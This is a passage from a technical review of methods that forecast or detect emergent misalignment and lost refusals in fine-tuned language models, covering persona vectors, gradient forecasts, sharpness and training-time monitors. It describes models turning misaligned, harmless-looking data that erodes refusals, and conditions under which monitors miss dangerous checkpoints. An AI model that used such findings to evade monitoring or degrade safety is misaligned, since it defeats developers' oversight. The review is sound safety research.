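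For the pressure test, the researchers added a reply to the conversation that violated the set, as if the model had written it, and had the user respond with "Tell me more". A robust model returns to its trained values instead of continuing to violate them. The researchers measured robustness as how often the model still followed the set after the inserted reply, in cases where it had followed the set without one. Coherence computed from persona vectors had a Spearman correlation of 0.43 with this robustness. Coherence computed from descriptions had a correlation of 0.12, which is compatible with chance. Under two other definitions of robustness, the correlations for persona vectors were 0.58 and 0.62.

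This is encouraging because the vectors predicted something other than the pairwise effects. But the researchers chose sets to cover a wide range of coherence, with equal numbers from the extremes and the middle. Most randomly chosen sets are presumably closer to the middle, where differences in coherence are smaller and would predict less. The experiment also used only one model and one training method.

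The researchers also used these vectors to sort 266 values from real conversations with Claude into four clusters: emotional attunement, rigour, stewardship of society, and integrity. When applied to the 49 trained values, these clusters grouped values with similar training effects better than two existing taxonomies did, one of which was based on descriptions. However, clusters computed from a different model overlapped only modestly with the originals (an adjusted Rand index of 0.24, where 1 means identical and 0 is the level expected by chance), so developers should probably not rely on the exact boundaries.

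### Which prompts will change

A developer may care more about which questions will get bad answers than about which values change. In emergent misalignment, a fine-tuned model can answer some questions harmlessly nearly every time and others much less reliably. Zhang and colleagues tried to predict these differences from the model's activations on the prompts before fine-tuning, without looking at any answers.

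They tested three combinations of model and dataset, using two versions of Qwen2.5-32B and two harmful datasets, risky financial advice and insecure code. For each test prompt, they took the activation **a** and 150 random directions **d**₁ to **d**₁₅₀, and computed the squared projections (**a** · **d**ⱼ)². They then fitted a Lasso regression, a linear model that sets many of its weights to zero, to predict the harmlessness of the fine-tuned model's answers from these 150 numbers. Judge models had scored harmlessness from 0 to 100. The table shows the results on held-out questions. The ranges cover different ways of extracting the activations.

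| Training data and test questions | Variance explained | Typical error | Typical error if we always guess the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial advice, 1,414 everyday questions | 39–44% | 20–21 points | 26–27 points |
| Financial advice, 320 questions about harm | 46–52% | 16–18 points | 24 points |
| Insecure code, 320 questions about harm | 22–38% | 19–21 points | 24 points |

The activations contain information about which questions are risky. Activations from the pretrained base model, which had never learned to follow instructions, worked about as well as those from the chat model. Scoring the base model's answers would have been less informative, since their scores correlated only about 0.3 on average with the fine-tuned model's scores on the same questions.

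But this forecast still needs labels. To fit the regression, the team needed judged answers from the fine-tuned model on hundreds of questions. The method can then extend those judgements to more questions of the same kind. Using it before training would mean fitting it on an earlier run and assuming that the next run will fail on the same questions. Zhang and colleagues point out that this assumption can't be entirely true, because different harmful datasets gave the same model different patterns of misalignment.

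Their other analysis needs no judge. It asks whether a test prompt whose activation resembles those of the training prompts will also change in a similar way. In the model before fine-tuning, they found the k main directions in which the activations of the training prompts vary. The overlap of a test prompt is

overlap = ‖projection of **a** onto the k directions‖ / ‖**a**‖,

where **a** is the test prompt's activation minus the average for the training prompts. If **a** is (3, 4) and the training prompts vary only along the first axis, the overlap is 3/5 = 0.6.

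After fine-tuning, the researchers measured how far each test prompt's activation had shifted and how well they could reconstruct that shift from the main directions of the training prompts' shifts. Test prompts with more overlap before fine-tuning shifted in more similar ways. At the middle layer, with the activation at the last token and k = 128, a curve based on overlap explained 84% of the variance, compared with 3% when random directions replaced the training prompts' directions.

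The result depended heavily on which layer and tokens the activations came from. At the final layer, overlap explained 26%. With activations averaged over all the prompt's tokens, it explained 25% at the middle layer and 18% at the final one. A developer could choose the layer by checking an earlier run, which requires forward passes but no judgements. The larger limitation is that overlap predicts where activations move but not whether the answers become harmful, which depends on what the training answers teach. A developer who already suspects a problem with the training answers could use overlap to decide which prompts to test first.

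### Does the choice of similarity measure matter?

Cosine similarity compares two vectors. To compare two models, researchers run both on the same inputs and compare the resulting matrices of activations, A and B, with one column per input. They have proposed many measures for this, including four that appear in the experiments below:

- Linear centered kernel alignment (CKA) is ‖ABᵀ‖² / (‖AAᵀ‖ ‖BBᵀ‖), which is 1 if the matrices are the same up to rotation and scale.
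- Orthogonal Procrustes distance rotates A to match B as closely as possible and measures what is left over, min ‖B − RA‖² over all rotations R.
- Projection-weighted canonical correlation analysis (PWCCA) looks for directions in the two models along which the activations correlate, and takes a weighted average of the correlations.
- Neighbour overlap lists the ten nearest inputs to each input in both models, and takes the share that appears in both lists.

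These measures can disagree about the same pair of models. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, checked three of them, CKA, Procrustes distance and PWCCA, against behaviour. They deleted directions from the last layer of BERT, starting with those along which the activations varied least. CKA did not show a change larger than the normal difference between models trained from different seeds until 97% of the directions were gone. By then, the accuracy of a simple sentiment classifier that read the activations had fallen from 80% to 63%. Procrustes distance showed a change that large at about 85%, and PWCCA at about 55%.

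The formula for CKA explains its insensitivity. Suppose activations vary with strengths 10, 3 and 3 along three directions, and some change wipes out the two weaker ones. CKA raises these strengths to the fourth power, so the strongest direction dominates and the similarity is still 0.99. After scaling both matrices to the same size, the squared Procrustes distance is 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 2, which shows the change much more clearly. CKA could therefore miss a dangerous change confined to a weak direction. A high CKA score may also be a poor guide to behaviour. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), a survey, describes an experiment in which researchers altered activations to produce whatever CKA scores they wanted, while the models' behaviour stayed almost the same.

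Ding and colleagues also tested whether activations on familiar inputs could predict behaviour on unfamiliar ones. They used the 100 BERT copies from McCoy and colleagues, which had nearly equal in-distribution accuracy but very different accuracy on HANS. They measured how far each copy's activations on ordinary sentences were from those of a reference copy, then correlated this distance with the difference in HANS accuracy. They repeated the procedure with other models and tests.

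| Test of OOD accuracy | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| HANS | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Antonyms | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| Numerical reasoning | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| Corrupted images | 0.06 | 0.04 | not computed |

On HANS, the activations revealed a difference between copies that ordinary accuracy scores did not. But the reference was the copy with the highest HANS accuracy, and finding it required labelled HANS examples. Without labels, a developer could see that two copies differ but not which is better. The choice of measure also mattered little compared with the choice of test. No measure worked well in the last two rows, and a developer could not have known in advance which row a new situation would resemble.

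In a more recent comparison, the measure mattered much more. Gröger, Damjanović and Brbić (2026), in *To Align or Not To Align*, wanted to predict which pretrained models would work well together. "Alignment" there means connecting an image model to a text model so that pictures match their captions, and has nothing to do with safety. They also studied merging, in which developers average the weights of two fine-tuned copies of a model and hope that the result keeps both skills. With identical inputs for every measure, the Spearman correlations with success were:

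| Measure | Connecting image and text models | Merging fine-tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbour overlap | 0.82 | 0.42 |
| Procrustes | 0.45 | 0.37 |
| CKA | 0.34 | 0.25 |

Neighbour overlap had only a small advantage over Procrustes for merging, which is closer to the question of whether two trained behaviours interfere with each other. A score that also accounts for how much the base model differs from models trained in other ways raised the correlation for merging to 0.70. Most of that improved result came from distinguishing good base models from bad ones. Among merges of the same base model, the median correlation was only 0.28, and for some base models it was negative. This harder case is the one that applies to a developer who has one model and wants to know which fine-tuning runs will conflict.

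Gröger and colleagues also show that calibration on past outcomes can fail badly. They trained a regression on the results of earlier merges, using only labels such as the model family and the task. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.91 with the actual results on randomly held-out merges. When they held out every model pretrained in a particular way, the correlation was −0.54, so the regression tended to rank the new merges in reverse order.

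Nobody has yet compared similarity measures in this way for language models' values. Liu and colleagues used cosine similarity throughout and varied the vectors. Using vectors from activations rather than descriptions raised the correlation from 0.05 to 0.45, while the choice of layer made little difference to the persona vectors' similarities. The first priority is therefore probably to choose well what the vectors represent.

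A robotics experiment found a very high correlation, but on little evidence. In *Semantic Anchoring for Robotic Action Representations*, Xu, Shi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned π₀, a model that turns camera images and written instructions into robot movements. At each checkpoint, they measured how well they could match the model's activations during an action to a separate text encoder's representation of the right instruction. This measurement requires actions paired with their instructions, but no results from new situations. The match was worse at every checkpoint than before fine-tuning. Success on familiar tasks rose almost throughout. Success on altered tasks first rose and then fell, much like the match, and the Spearman correlation between the two was 0.943.

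That figure comes from six checkpoints of one training run. With six points, 0.943 means that the two rankings are identical except for one swap of neighbouring ranks. Only 6 of the 720 possible orderings would agree at least this closely, but checkpoints from one run are not random draws. Any two quantities that rise early and fall late would correlate strongly, even if neither affected the other. An intervention gives better evidence. When Xu and colleagues added a training objective that kept the activations close to the instructions, success on altered tasks with a real two-armed robot improved by up to 21.5%.

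## Can the first training step or the shape of the loss predict the outcome?

A comparison of activations describes the model before training but leaves out the training itself. A developer can also compute the direction in which the first training step would move the weights, and check how a small move in that direction would affect the model's answers to unrelated questions. This method uses gradients with respect to the weights, whereas Sun and colleagues represented a dataset using gradients with respect to activations. The direction describes only the start of a run, because the gradient changes as the weights move. How fast it changes depends on the curvature of the loss, so several teams have also looked for warning signs in the shape of the loss.

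### A forecast from the first step

Nadaf scores each test question by how strongly the model prefers a misaligned answer a⁺ to an aligned answer a⁻ of similar length. For question qᵢ, this margin is

Mᵢ = log p(a⁺ | qᵢ) − log p(a⁻ | qᵢ).

The forecast for a dataset takes three steps:

1. Compute the gradient of the training loss on 64 training examples. Replace each entry by its sign and reverse it. Apart from its length, the resulting vector u is the first step that Adam, a standard training algorithm, would take.
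2. Compute the gradient of the margin Mᵢ with respect to the same weights.
3. Take the inner product Rᵢ = ∇Mᵢ · u. If it is positive, the first step makes the misaligned answer more probable relative to the aligned one.

Suppose a model has two weights and the training gradient is (3, −0.5), so u is (−1, 1). If one question's margin gradient is (−2, 1), its inner product with u is 3 and the margin should rise. If another question's margin gradient is (1, 0.4), the inner product is −0.6 and the margin should fall slightly.

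Nadaf fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct three times on insecure code and three times on the educational version of the same code, then measured the margins at six checkpoints between step 20 and step 375. Across 75 groups of related questions, the first-step forecast and the actual change in the margin had a Pearson correlation, which measures how closely data follow a straight line, of 0.77 to 0.80 at every checkpoint. The Spearman correlations were lower, between 0.62 and 0.67.

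Most of the change came early, which makes the forecast's long range less impressive. The average margin had risen by 37.4 nats (natural-log units) after 20 steps of training on insecure code, and by a total of 39.5 nats after 375 steps.

### Movable questions and harmful datasets

These correlations compare questions within the same kind of run, but a developer usually wants to know which dataset is dangerous, and the forecast is much less useful for that. The forecasts for the two code datasets had a correlation of 0.99, and the forecast from one predicted the changes caused by the other nearly as well as its own. The method mostly detects which questions have margins that move easily under any training.

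To compare datasets, Nadaf divided the inner product by the lengths of both vectors, which gives a cosine:

| Direction in weight space | Average cosine with the margin gradient |
|---|---|
| First step on insecure code | 0.0194 |
| First step on secure code | 0.0184 |
| First step on educational insecure code | 0.0179 |
| First step on benign chat | 0.0235 |
| First step on insecure code with requests and answers mismatched | 0.0317 |
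| Total weight change of three misaligned models | 0.0028 to 0.0037 |
| Random direction | 0.000003 |

A developer who ranked datasets by this number would rate benign chat as more dangerous than insecure code. The weight changes from training on bad medical, financial and sports advice, which did produce misaligned models, had the lowest cosines of any direction except the random one. The first step therefore points in a rather different direction from the overall weight change that produces a misaligned model.

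When the code is identical, the first training step detects the difference in intent. The inner product was higher for insecure code than for the educational version in 69% of the question groups, by about 7% on average. But the judged answers did not distinguish the two datasets, so a developer who relied on the gradient could not have confirmed the difference from the model's behaviour.

One reason may be that a higher margin doesn't necessarily change what the model writes. The average margin before training was −79 nats, so after a rise of 39.5 the model still strongly favoured the aligned answers. In another experiment, Nadaf trained separately on bad advice from four domains and on the same amount of benign data. The bad advice raised the log-probability of the misaligned answers by 128 nats, and the benign data raised it by 115. Yet judges found 26.9% of answers misaligned after training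 on the bad advice and 1.0% after training on the benign data.

In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) measured a similar margin in three misaligned versions of a smaller model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. Fine-tuning raised the margin in 149 of 150 comparisons, but the models gave misaligned answers to a separate set of questions only 27% to 35% of the time. They caution that the margin does not directly estimate how often a model will write misaligned answers.

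The margin also depends on labelled answer pairs. Nadaf sampled the candidate answers from three already misaligned models and used a judge model to sort them, so the pairs cover only the kinds of misbehaviour those models showed. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) also compares gradients of insecure-code examples with gradients of harmful answers, but it takes the answers from the misaligned models themselves, so the method is better suited to tracing a failure to its source than to forecasting it.

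### A persona that exists before training

According to Nadaf, a training step on insecure code can affect answers about marriage or politics because the model already represents what kind of person is writing, and bad training examples shift this representation. To look for this representation, Nadaf had the original model read the same answers under two descriptions of the writer, one reckless and one careful. Because the answers were identical, differences in the activations had to come from the descriptions. For each of four domains (medicine, finance, sports and code), the four main directions of these differences formed a persona subspace. On a scale from 0 to 1, the subspaces overlapped by 0.51 on average, compared with less than 0.001 for random subspaces. About 82% of their shared core lay outside a similar core for writing style.

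Two interventions tested whether the subspace matters for behaviour:

- Nadaf removed it from the activations at three layers throughout a fine-tuning run that otherwise produced 27.7% misaligned answers. The rate fell to 0%. Removing a random subspace of the same size left it at 27.5%.
- Adding the subspace's leading direction to the activations of the untouched model produced up to 45.4% misaligned answers. A random vector of the same length produced none.

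These results are much stronger evidence than a correlation, but removing the subspace also eliminated the narrow behaviour the training was meant to teach, and may have made the model unable to play any bad character. Removing it only after training got rid of about a third of the misaligned answers, so a finished model can also express misalignment in other ways.

Haseeb and Tahir found a further sign that the three misaligned models share a mechanism. They ranked the attention heads (components that move information between tokens) by how strongly each pushed the activations towards misalignment. Three of the top five heads were the same in all three models. Replacing the outputs of each model's top five heads with the original model's outputs cut misaligned answers from 39–51% to 11–23%, although the test used only nine questions.

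A developer can use written contrast pairs, instead of judged answers, to find the persona subspace before training. But Nadaf used the subspace to change behaviour and did not test whether it could rank new datasets by risk.

### Flat minima and separate basins

The gradient gives only the slope of the loss at one point. Researchers had long suspected that the shape of the loss around a trained model's weights could indicate how well the model generalizes. A minimum is flat if small changes to the weights barely raise the loss, and sharp if they raise it steeply. A new distribution can be thought of as a slight shift of the loss surface, which should raise the loss less in a flat minimum.

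Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023), in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, tested this idea on modern networks. Their main measure was the largest increase in training loss that small weight changes δ can cause:

sharpness = max [L(w + δ) − L(w)], with |δᵢ| ≤ ρ|wᵢ| for every weight wᵢ.

The limit on each change is proportional to the weight because some networks compute the same function after we double the weights in one layer and halve them in the next. With a fixed limit, the two versions would have different sharpness.

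The sharpness measure predicted generalization poorly. Among 56 image classifiers trained on ImageNet, its correlation with error on ordinary and shifted images was close to zero or negative. Across the experiments, which also included fine-tuned BERT models, sharpness mostly reflected training settings such as the learning rate. In several cases, sharper minima consistently had lower out-of-distribution error. Results from a simple model in which the cause of good generalization is known suggested that the right measure of sharpness depends heavily on the data.

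Comparing where different models sit on the loss surface worked better. Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, studied the 100 BERT copies from McCoy and colleagues. For two copies with weights θ_A and θ_B, they measured the in-distribution loss along the straight line between them. The barrier is the most by which the loss rises above a straight interpolation between the endpoints:

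barrier = max over α of [L(αθ_A + (1 − α)θ_B) − αL(θ_A) − (1 − α)L(θ_B)].

If both copies have a loss of 0.4 and the model halfway between them has a loss of 0.7, the barrier is at least 0.3. The researchers grouped the copies using the largest barrier anywhere on the line between them.

The copies formed two clusters, with low barriers inside each cluster and high barriers between them. Models in one cluster tended to treat a sentence as an unordered set of words, while models in the other used syntax. Cluster membership predicted accuracy on the doctor-and-lawyer pairs from HANS much better than sharpness did. On a paraphrase task, models near the centre of a cluster stayed there as training continued, so a developer might be able to recognize a model's strategy early.

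As with similarity measures, only labels can show which cluster is better, and the answer depends on the test. The syntax-aware copies did better on reordered words, but they tended to use a different shortcut, treating any clause inside a sentence as implied by it (for example, treating "if the bus is late, we will walk" as implying that the bus is late).

*Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* (2022) reports a similar pattern in image classifiers. Pairs of models with no loss barrier between them behaved alike when the researchers altered a misleading cue, while pairs with a barrier relied on different features. For emergent misalignment, though, there may be no cluster of better-aligned models. Zhang and colleagues tried different learning schedules on one narrow dataset and found no strong run with better alignment at a similar or lower training loss.

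### Harm that the first step does not show

Some side effects of fine-tuning follow directly from the gradients. *Local Edits, Global Spillover* (Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues) considers fine-tuning on a few examples. Training moves the weights along the gradients of the model's outputs on those examples, which also changes the outputs on other inputs that depend on the same weight directions. For example, training a linear model f(x) = w · x on the input (1, 0) changes only the first weight, but this changes the output for every input whose first coordinate isn't zero, however far it is from the training example.

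The researchers prove a lower bound on this spillover that grows with the square of the overlap between the two sets of directions. In their tests on small synthetic models, penalizing weight changes reduced how far the weights moved, but large overlaps still caused large spillover. A developer could compute the overlap from unlabelled inputs. The overlap indicates how much outputs will change, but not whether they will get worse. The bound also weakens as the number of training examples grows.

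Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, ask what happens when there is almost no overlap at the start. Their theory uses the Fisher information matrix F, which measures how strongly the model's probabilities respond to changes in the weights. If g is the gradient of log p(y | x) for a safe answer y to prompt x, then F is the average of ggᵀ. When the weights change by a small amount Δ, the average log-probability of the safe answers falls by about

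½ ΔᵀFΔ.

The eigenvectors of F with the largest eigenvalues span the alignment-sensitive subspace. Small changes to the weights reduce safety a lot within this subspace, but only a little in other directions. If the subspace had 1,000 dimensions in a model with a billion weights, only about a millionth of a random step's squared length would lie inside it, so we might expect unrelated fine-tuning to be safe.

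Springer and colleagues argue that it often isn't, under what they call the Alignment Instability Condition. This has three parts:

- **Low-rank sensitivity:** a few directions account for nearly all the curvature in F.
- **Initial orthogonality:** the first fine-tuning gradient has almost no component in those directions.
- **Curvature coupling:** as the weights move, the gradient turns towards the sensitive directions at a rate of at least γ, measured so that more sensitive directions count for more.

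Let g₀ be the fine-tuning gradient at the start and H the matrix of second derivatives of the fine-tuning loss. After a short training time t, the weights have moved by approximately

−t g₀ + ½t² H g₀.

The first term has almost no component in the sensitive subspace, so movement there comes from the second term and grows with t². The safety loss depends on the square of this movement, so it grows at least as fast as γ²t⁴/8. Doubling the training time multiplies this bound by 16, whereas it would multiply the loss by only 4 if the gradient pointed into the sensitive subspace from the start.

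This can happen even in a model with two weights, x and y. Suppose both start at zero, the safety loss is 50y², and the fine-tuning loss is −x − 0.2xy. At first, training changes only x, which has no effect on safety, so a forecast based on the first step would predict no risk. But once x is positive, increasing y also lowers the fine-tuning loss. At time 1, y is about 0.1 and the safety loss is about 0.5. At time 2, y is about 0.4 and the safety loss is about 8.

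The general theory depends on strong assumptions. The original model must already give safe answers with exactly the ideal probabilities, although a weaker version only requires the quadratic formula to give a lower bound near the start. Training must follow the exact gradient in infinitely small steps, whereas developers use batches of examples and algorithms such as Adam. Training must also be short, but long enough for the t² term to outgrow any small overlap at the start.

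The proof also has a gap. It subtracts an error term that can grow with t³, which is larger than t⁴ for small t, so the lower bound can fall below zero and guarantee nothing. The example with two weights avoids this problem only because its safety loss is exactly quadratic. Springer and colleagues did not test the fourth-power law experimentally or measure γ, which they consider to require too much computation currently. The law also concerns the log-probability of safe answers, and the share of harmful answers may grow differently.

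### Does overlap predict lost safety?

Springer and colleagues tested a simpler prediction, that fine-tuning does more harm when its weight changes overlap more with the sensitive directions. They estimated F from 100 safe answers and confirmed that a few directions dominate it. To score a finished fine-tuning run with weight changes ΔW, they compressed F and ΔW with the same random projection and calculated the overlap, ΔWᵀFΔW.

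Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B were fine-tuned on seven datasets, and a judge model rated their answers to 520 harmful requests from 1 (harmless) to 5. The table shows the ratings when all the weights were trained.

| Training data | Overlap score | Harmfulness, Qwen | Harmfulness, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1.24 | 1.11 |
| Dialogue summaries | Low | 2.15 | 1.77 |
| 100 random instructions | Low | 2.92 | 1.76 |
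| 100 school mathematics problems | Low | 3.42 | 1.38 |
| 100 instructions selected by gradient | Not clearly above the low group | 3.68 | 3.70 |
| Risky financial advice | High | 3.78 | 3.82 |
| Bad medical advice | High | 3.86 | 3.65 |
| Answers to harmful requests | High | 3.98 | 4.51 |

The score separated harmful advice from ordinary data, but it missed the gradient-selected instructions, which look ordinary and made both models much more harmful. The mathematics problems had low overlap, but they made Qwen almost as harmful as the financial advice did. When the researchers trained LoRA weights instead, the overlap score no longer clearly tracked harmfulness. Some LoRA runs did no measurable harm. Llama scored 1.10 after LoRA training on summaries or on mathematics, compared with 1.11 before, so fine-tuning does not always reduce safety.

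The score requires the weight changes from a finished training run, so it lets developers skip judging answers but not training the model. Springer and colleagues present the score as an explanation of emergent misalignment, but their test measures whether models comply with explicit harmful requests. The insecure-code models of Betley and colleagues typically still refused such requests, so a score that predicts lost refusals could miss emergent misalignment.

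### Sharpness after benign fine-tuning

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, also studied the loss of refusals in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They trained some copies further on refusals until none of these copies answered the harmful test requests, then fine-tuned all the copies on 100 ordinary instructions. Afterwards, the Llama copy trained on about 10,000 refusals complied with 59.6% of the harmful requests, and the one trained on 256 refusals complied with 85.7%. In a parallel experiment, Llama's accuracy on science questions fell much less, from 90.9% to 77.4%.

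The researchers computed F separately for each block of weights and used its largest eigenvalue as a measure of sharpness. Like Springer and colleagues, they found that safety depends on few directions. In the original model, the top directions accounted for 49% of the measured curvature for refusals, compared with 27% for science questions. Similarly, Nadaf found that the loss curved about seven times as much along weight directions shared by misaligned models' updates as along random ones.

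Both teams also found that harmless-looking data can damage safety. Guo and colleagues selected the 100 instructions whose gradients conflicted least with safety. With one selection method, the Llama models complied with 53% to 55% of harmful requests after fine-tuning on these instructions, compared with 63% to 83% after fine-tuning on random ones. With another method, the low-conflict instructions did more damage than random ones in one of three models. First-order conflict partly predicts how severe the damage will be, but low conflict does not make a dataset safe.

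Springer and colleagues assume that an aligned model sits at a sharp point, where small weight changes in the sensitive directions do a lot of damage, but Guo and colleagues found that refusal training had reduced sharpness about a hundredfold in most layers. After fine-tuning on the 100 instructions, the middle layers became even flatter, but sharpness in the last layer rose by a factor of 11.2, compared with only 1.2 after fine-tuning on science questions. A few directions can dominate F even when all its eigenvalues are small, so both teams can be right about how concentrated the sensitivity is. But small eigenvalues imply that the same weight change does less damage.

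The increase in sharpness may partly be a symptom of the failure. Guo and colleagues calculate F from the gradients of log-probabilities for fixed refusals, and these gradients are small when the model is already very likely to give those refusals. If there are only two possible answers and the model refuses with probability p, the squared gradient with respect to the difference in their scores is (1 − p)², which is 0.0001 when p is 0.99 and 0.25 when p is 0.5. Refusal training would therefore lower the measured sharpness, and losing the refusals would raise it again. To use sharpness as a warning, a developer would need to know that it rises before the refusals disappear, but Guo and colleagues compared only the models before and after fine-tuning.

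Methods that limit sharpness or restrict weight changes helped mainly in short runs. With LoRA, the three Llama models complied with 2% to 25% of harmful requests after training on 100 instructions, and 31% to 59% after 5,000. After the 100-instruction runs, ten safety examples brought compliance back to 0%, which suggests that the models had kept much of what they needed to recognize harmful requests.

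A developer who measured F only once, before training, would have missed the elevenfold increase in the last layer, even though the runs with 100 instructions lasted only about 25 steps. Springer and colleagues treat changes in F during training as a minor correction, which may be reasonable only very close to the starting point.

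## Can activations watched during training give a reliable alarm?

A developer who saves checkpoints can measure the model repeatedly during training, so they never have to predict far ahead. For an alarm, the developer computes a number at every checkpoint that should cross a threshold when misalignment appears. Researchers have built such numbers from activations in two main ways. Nghiem and colleagues chose seven traits in advance and tracked them. A team at OpenAI used a second network to find features, then looked for those that became more active in misaligned models.

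### From seven traits to one prediction

Nghiem and colleagues fine-tuned four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and fitted a separate monitor for each. The monitor takes four steps:

1. Before fine-tuning, compute a direction for each of seven traits from written contrast pairs. The traits are honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (accepting correction), sycophancy and confidence.
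2. Every ten training steps, run 115 prompts that do not mention these traits through the model. One asks how neural networks learn, and another comes from a lonely user. Average the activations at the last token of each prompt.
3. Measure how far this average has moved along each trait direction since the start of training. The seven results form the drift vector.
4. Use a regression fitted on calibration runs to turn the drift vector into a predicted share of misaligned answers. The alarm sounds if the prediction is above 6%.

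If **h**₀ is the average activation before training, **h**ₖ the average at checkpoint k and **d**ₜ the direction of trait t, the drift along that trait is

(**h**ₖ − **h**₀) · **d**ₜ / ‖**h**₀‖.

Suppose ‖**h**₀‖ is 10. If the projection on harmlessness falls from 2.0 to 1.4, its entry in the drift vector is −0.06. If the projection on power-seeking rises from 0.5 to 0.8, its entry is 0.03.

The best regression was a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. Each tree groups checkpoints using yes-or-no tests, such as whether harmlessness has fallen by more than 0.05. Its prediction for a new checkpoint is the average outcome of the calibration checkpoints in the same group. A random forest therefore can't predict more misalignment than the highest level in its calibration data.

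Preparing the alarm takes many judged answers, although new runs need none. GPT-4o judged about 45,000 answers, 72 from each of the 624 calibration checkpoints. Before that, Claude Haiku drafted the 70 instructions behind the trait directions, and the researchers selected and refined them by hand. Another judge model helped choose the layer.

### Simpler alarms miss more

The main test used 468 checkpoints from 36 runs on three new datasets. A checkpoint counted as dangerous if more than 6% of its answers were misaligned, and 217 did. The table compares the monitor with alarms that Nghiem and colleagues built from other measurements and fitted on the same calibration runs.

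| Measurement | Dangerous checkpoints missed | Safe checkpoints flagged | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven traits, random forest | 1.8% | 2.0% | 0.989 |
| Seven traits, linear regression | 16.6% | 21.1% | 0.936 |
| Training loss | 47.0% | 15.9% | 0.763 |
| Size of the weight change, one number | 50.2% | 16.7% | 0.760 |
| Size of the weight change, by layer | 17.1% | 10.8% | 0.937 |
| Size of the activation drift | 24.0% | 2.0% | 0.959 |
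| One "evil" trait direction | 3.7% | 25.5% | 0.939 |
| Seven main directions of the drift (PCA) | 18.0% | 2.0% | 0.957 |
| 256 sparse autoencoder features | 31.8% | 19.9% | 0.873 |

Training loss was a poor alarm because it falls whether or not the training answers are harmful. The total size of the weight change was no better, although measuring it layer by layer helped a lot. The single "evil" direction caught nearly all dangerous checkpoints but also flagged a quarter of the safe ones. Principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which data vary most without anyone naming traits, produced few false alarms but missed ten times as many dangerous checkpoints as the seven-trait monitor. The sparse autoencoder was small and took only seconds to train, so its result is weak evidence about larger ones.

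One direction accounted for 78.6% of the variation in the drift vectors of the calibration runs. Movement along it mostly meant becoming less harmless, less helpful and more power-seeking. But position along this direction was not enough to predict the rate of misaligned answers. Two runs of the same Llama model ended at almost the same position, yet one gave 4.0% misaligned answers and the other 29.2%, and their full drift vectors differed.

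The choice of traits also mattered. The random forest missed 36.9% of dangerous checkpoints when the researchers replaced the seven traits with qualities such as humour, warmth and formality, and 43.9% when they used random directions. But the traits are better understood as coordinates than as separate measurements of honesty or sycophancy. Honesty, harmlessness and corrigibility alone produced the same alarms as all seven, and the most informative traits largely differed between models.

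The headline result is less general than it looks. All the dangerous checkpoints came from two new datasets of bad advice, one on finance and the other on medicine, law and security, and the calibration data also included bad medical advice. The third new dataset, of number sequences with negative associations, produced no dangerous checkpoints in these models. The test therefore mainly shows that the monitor can transfer from one kind of bad advice to another.

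The choice of regression also made a large difference. With boosted trees, another nonlinear method, the monitor missed 2.3% of dangerous checkpoints but flagged 11.6% of safe ones. In cross-validation on the calibration data, the three regressions had almost the same balanced accuracy, between 70.5% and 71.7%. A developer could not have known from these scores that the random forest would do so much better on the new datasets.

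### Harmful change and ordinary change

Any fine-tuning changes a model's activations, so an alarm must distinguish harmful changes from ordinary ones. To test whether it can, Nghiem and colleagues used a dataset of first-person stories that endorse recklessness in extreme sports. GPT-4o wrote a safety-conscious story for each prompt in the dataset. They then fine-tuned all four models on each version, with three random seeds.

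The reckless stories led to misaligned answers 7.4% to 26.4% of the time, depending on the model, and the careful ones at most 0.5% of the time. The careful stories still caused considerable drift. In Llama, they caused 72% as much drift as the reckless stories, but the monitor predicted only 21% as much misalignment. Without any new calibration, the monitor missed 6 of 96 dangerous checkpoints and flagged 2 of 216 safe ones.

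Four of the six misses came from the Qwen model, which had only eight dangerous checkpoints. All six missed checkpoints had misalignment rates between 6% and 8.3%, close to the threshold. With 72 judged answers, four misaligned answers make 5.6% and five make 6.9%, so a single answer can decide whether a checkpoint counts as dangerous. Some of the misses may therefore be due to noise in the outcome measure, which also affects the main test.

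### When the alarm sounds

In the main test, 24 runs became dangerous. The alarm sounded before the judged misalignment rate passed 6% in four of them, at the same checkpoint in 16, and afterwards in four. The average lead was 0.4 training steps, with checkpoints ten steps apart. The monitor can save a developer from judging every checkpoint, but it rarely gives advance warning. All five alarms counted as false were early, because they came from runs that later became dangerous.

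An alarm that goes off when emergent misalignment begins can still be useful, because *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found that models had, on average, already learned 93% of the trained task by then.

Behaviour itself may give an earlier warning in some cases. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Park, Chauhan and Liu (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on flawed medical data and had GPT-4.1 mini score the answers every two steps. Made-up facts increased from step 2, and malicious answers began at steps 14 to 16. The researchers report a lead of 18 to 22 checkpoints, but these onsets are at most seven checkpoints apart. On flawed mathematics data, made-up facts also became common while malice stayed near zero, so an alarm based on made-up facts would have been false. This method also needs judged answers at every checkpoint, which a label-free signal is meant to avoid.

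### Where calibration stops working

Nghiem and colleagues tested how well their monitor worked under conditions different from those it was calibrated on. The table shows the results for the random forest with a threshold of 6%.

| Change | Dangerous checkpoints missed | Safe checkpoints flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 rewords the trait instructions | 8.8% | 2.0% |
| Training changes all the weights instead of LoRA weights | 21.7% | 0% |
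| Calibration includes no bad advice | 7.6% | 5.3% |
| Calibration includes neither bad advice nor extreme sports | 68.0% | 0% |
| New model: Phi-4 14B | 0% | 7.4% |
| New model: Qwen 2.5 14B | 100% | 0% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B, after calibration on its own runs | 16.4% | 0% |
| The model is already misaligned at the start | 100% | 0% |

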